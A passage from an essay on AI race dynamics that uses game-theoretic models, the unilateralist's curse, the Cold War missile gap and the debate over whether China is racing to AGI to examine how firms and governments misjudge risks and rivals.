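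Even a slight bias can matter if the hazard is close to the cutoff. Firms that believe the hazard is 1.9 percent when it is 2.1 percent will race. Racing reduces the value of their profits by only about 2 percent, but creates a 34 percent chance of disaster within 20 years. In the optimal-expectations model, people restrain their wishful thinking only because mistakes hurt them, and this mistake would hardly hurt the firms. Firms that believe the hazard is 0.2 percent when it is 1 percent make a larger error, but they would have raced anyway.

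One firm that underestimates the hazard is enough to start a race. If it believes the hazard is 1 percent when it is really 3 percent, it will race whatever its rival does. The rival may know the true figure, but slowing down alone is worthwhile only above 5 percent, so the rival will race too. An outsider who saw both racing could not tell which had underestimated the hazard.

Pessimism about safety research can also lead firms to race. The 2 percent cutoff assumes that safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained AI development. If firms thought it advanced at only a tenth of the unrestrained speed, they would expect pacing to mean almost stopping and would put the cutoff at 3.6 percent. They would then race at a hazard of 3 percent, even if they had estimated the hazard correctly. A campaigner who convinces a company that safety research is making little or no progress might make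 the company less willing to slow down.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

These firms care only about their own profits, but too many risky projects can go ahead even if everyone wants what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who can each carry out a project alone. Each estimates its value honestly, with some random error. A harmful project will go ahead unless every actor recognises the harm. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

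If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers each have an independent 15 percent chance of wrongly judging a project safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. With ten developers it is 80 percent. This is true even if the developers are not biased, because some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic, but only the optimists' mistakes affect the outcome.

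Bias makes the problem worse. If ambition raised each of the five developers' chance of error from 15 to 25 percent, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 56 to 76 percent. If only one developer's chance of error rose, but to 50 percent, the chance that at least one went ahead would still reach 74 percent.

If each of five AI companies has a 15 percent chance of making an error, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent when their errors are independent and 15 percent when they all always make the same judgement. The real figure probably lies between the two, because companies that hire one another's staff, read the same research and use similar tests are unlikely to err independently.

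Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. A developer inclined to go ahead could ask why the others have not, and require stronger evidence than it would if it alone could act. In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, disputes the common view that the curse affects every group of agents, however they reason. The objection is fair, but a developer will make the correction only if it cares about the common good.

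A majority vote would help much more. If five developers each have an independent 15 percent chance of error, the chance that at least three wrongly approve a project is under 3 percent. But voting can't remove a bias that most of the voters share. If ambition gave each developer a 60 percent chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the project 68 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A scientist who refused to work on AGI for that reason would have no vote at a meeting of AGI companies.

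The curse can also block beneficial projects. Suppose any one of five actors can veto a beneficial project, and each has a 15 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance of a veto is again 56 percent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though national interest explains some vetoes.

Both supporters and opponents of slowing AI development can use this argument. If every major power had to approve a new AI system, one overcautious government could deprive the world of the system's benefits. But a pause that works only if every developer joins has the same weakness, because one developer that wrongly believes the pause is harmful can make it fail.

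Critics object that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that history may not support them. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Neither reply shows that unilateral action has done more harm than good. But even a good average record provides little reassurance when a single failure could be irreversible.

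### The missile gap

Another of their examples involved a belief about a rival. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the American project because he thought he had overestimated the German threat.

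The United States overestimated a rival on a much larger scale in the late 1950s. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In early 1960, the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. They cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). According to a later estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviet Union had deployed its first intercontinental missile on only four launchers.

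Much of this was honest error. The agencies could track Soviet test flights but not production or deployment, and they reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence did not prove that no missiles existed. They then assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many missiles as they could, because the weapon seemed so valuable. But the first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the leaders probably decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this kind of mistake mirror-imaging, in which analysts expect an adversary to do what their own side would do. American analysts had already made the same mistake in 1955, when they predicted that the Soviets would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

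There were also signs that the military services' interests influenced their estimates. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, often dissented from the joint estimates because it thought them too low. The Army, which competed with it for money, often thought them too high. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, partly because he took the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" as a sign that it had many missiles. But the Soviet leaders could have been aggressive to hide their weakness.

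The Air Force's interests cannot explain most of the error, because all the agencies jointly produced the estimate of 140 to 200 launchers after sharing their evidence and consulting outside experts. In its own history, the CIA blamed poor evidence. It had a reason to do so, but the sharp correction after better intelligence arrived supports that explanation.

Politicians in both countries made strategic statements. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile strength. In the United States, John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap while campaigning for president in 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, the historian Dwayne Day suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after he received an intelligence briefing. A change in tone might show what he had learned from it. But repeating the warning afterward would not prove he was insincere, because the intelligence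 agencies themselves did not have definitive proof against it until late 1961.

The United States overestimated Soviet missile forces during the missile gap, but governments do not always exaggerate their rivals' strength. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which it expected a gap. An analyst who saw in 1961 that the gap did not exist, and assumed that other estimates were also too high, would have underestimated Soviet deployments.

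### Was China racing to AGI?

The claim that China is racing to AGI combines three claims that need different evidence: that Chinese companies want to build it, that their models are close behind American ones, and that the Chinese government has made it a national goal.

There is good evidence for the first two. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said that they want to build AGI, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that made many Americans think the race was much closer than they had believed. The evidence for the third was weak as of May 2026. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore" ways to develop general AI. The government also had not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project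 would probably require. A large project would be hard to hide, though the government could have kept an early one secret.

American officials may have made the same honest mistake as the missile analysts. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, warns that their picture of China's priorities is increasingly unrealistic. The vocabulary can also mislead, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something more like electricity than a decisive weapon.

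Companies can also have motives to overstate the threat from China. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large military contracts. Companies also tend to define victory in ways that suit them. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, whereas Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on chip exports. Both may be sincere, since a company that sells chips has more reason to notice the benefits of selling them.

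The clearest allegation of a strategic statement concerns Sam Altman. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Altman may still have believed it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in a January 2025 phone call he told Trump the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's presidency. He had said much the same in public, but the call is weak evidence that he meant it, because he was preparing a major announcement with the incoming administration.

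Advocates of restraint had a motive to underestimate China, because a pause is easier to justify if the nearest rival is far behind. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, accuses people concerned about AI safety of underestimating China and then refusing to admit it. One of its examples is Connor Leahy, a campaigner against the race, who had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that only Americans were driving the race at the time, and that others had since joined.

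His forecast has held up poorly, but the post treats evidence that Chinese companies had caught up as evidence that China was racing to AGI. The post also criticizes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had pointed out that a 793-page report to Congress contained no evidence for a claim by one of its commissioners that China was racing. Lovely's point could be correct whether or not China was racing. He also said he would change his mind if, for example, the government concentrated large amounts of computing power in a national project. The post's author rejected this test because China had already caught up.

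### When talk of a race helps to start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric. The distinction matters because talk of a race can change what rivals do even if it is mistaken at first. After the Trump administration declared in 2025 that the United States was racing for "global dominance" in AI, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way for an American belief about China to lead China to act as Americans expected.

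Race rhetoric can also help companies get policies they already wanted. In its advice on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Competition with China might justify some of those proposals, but it helps to ask whether each would still be worthwhile if China were not racing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author, so it is not an independent assessment of his view. His argument is also weaker if Chinese leaders would have pursued AGI anyway once they saw what the technology could do.

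### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable that if one company doesn't build it, another will, and that this gives governments an excuse not to act. The belief is comfortable for people who might otherwise feel responsible, such as an engineer who thinks the project would go ahead without her or a minister who thinks regulation would only move it abroad.

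Part of the appeal of racing comes from confusing the claim that somebody will eventually build AGI with the claim that one company's restraint would make no difference to when that happens or how dangerous it is. The first claim may well be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger for both firms, at least until a racing rival catches up.

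People have also stopped dangerous work before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The halt lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. But the halt was short, and the scientists did not have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

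A company must also be quite sure that its rival will race for racing to be the better choice. Suppose again that there are two firms with the invented numbers, that the hazard is 3 percent, and that each firm sees what the other has developed only after a year's delay. A firm can race from the start, or pace until it sees its rival race and then race too. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the following values, in years of current profit.

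| | Rival would pace if the firm did | Rival races whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces first | 25 | 19 |
| Firm races from the start | 20.6 | 20 |

Pacing first costs the firm about one year of profit if the rival is determined to race, but gains it more than four years of profit if the rival is willing to pace. Pacing first is therefore the better choice if the firm believes there is at least an 18 percent chance that its rival is willing.

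If two firms each see a 10 percent chance that the other will slow down, both will race. A year later, each will see that the other raced and conclude that its estimate was right, even if both would have slowed down had they expected the other to. Their experience can never correct the mistake, because neither has found out how its rival would respond to restraint.
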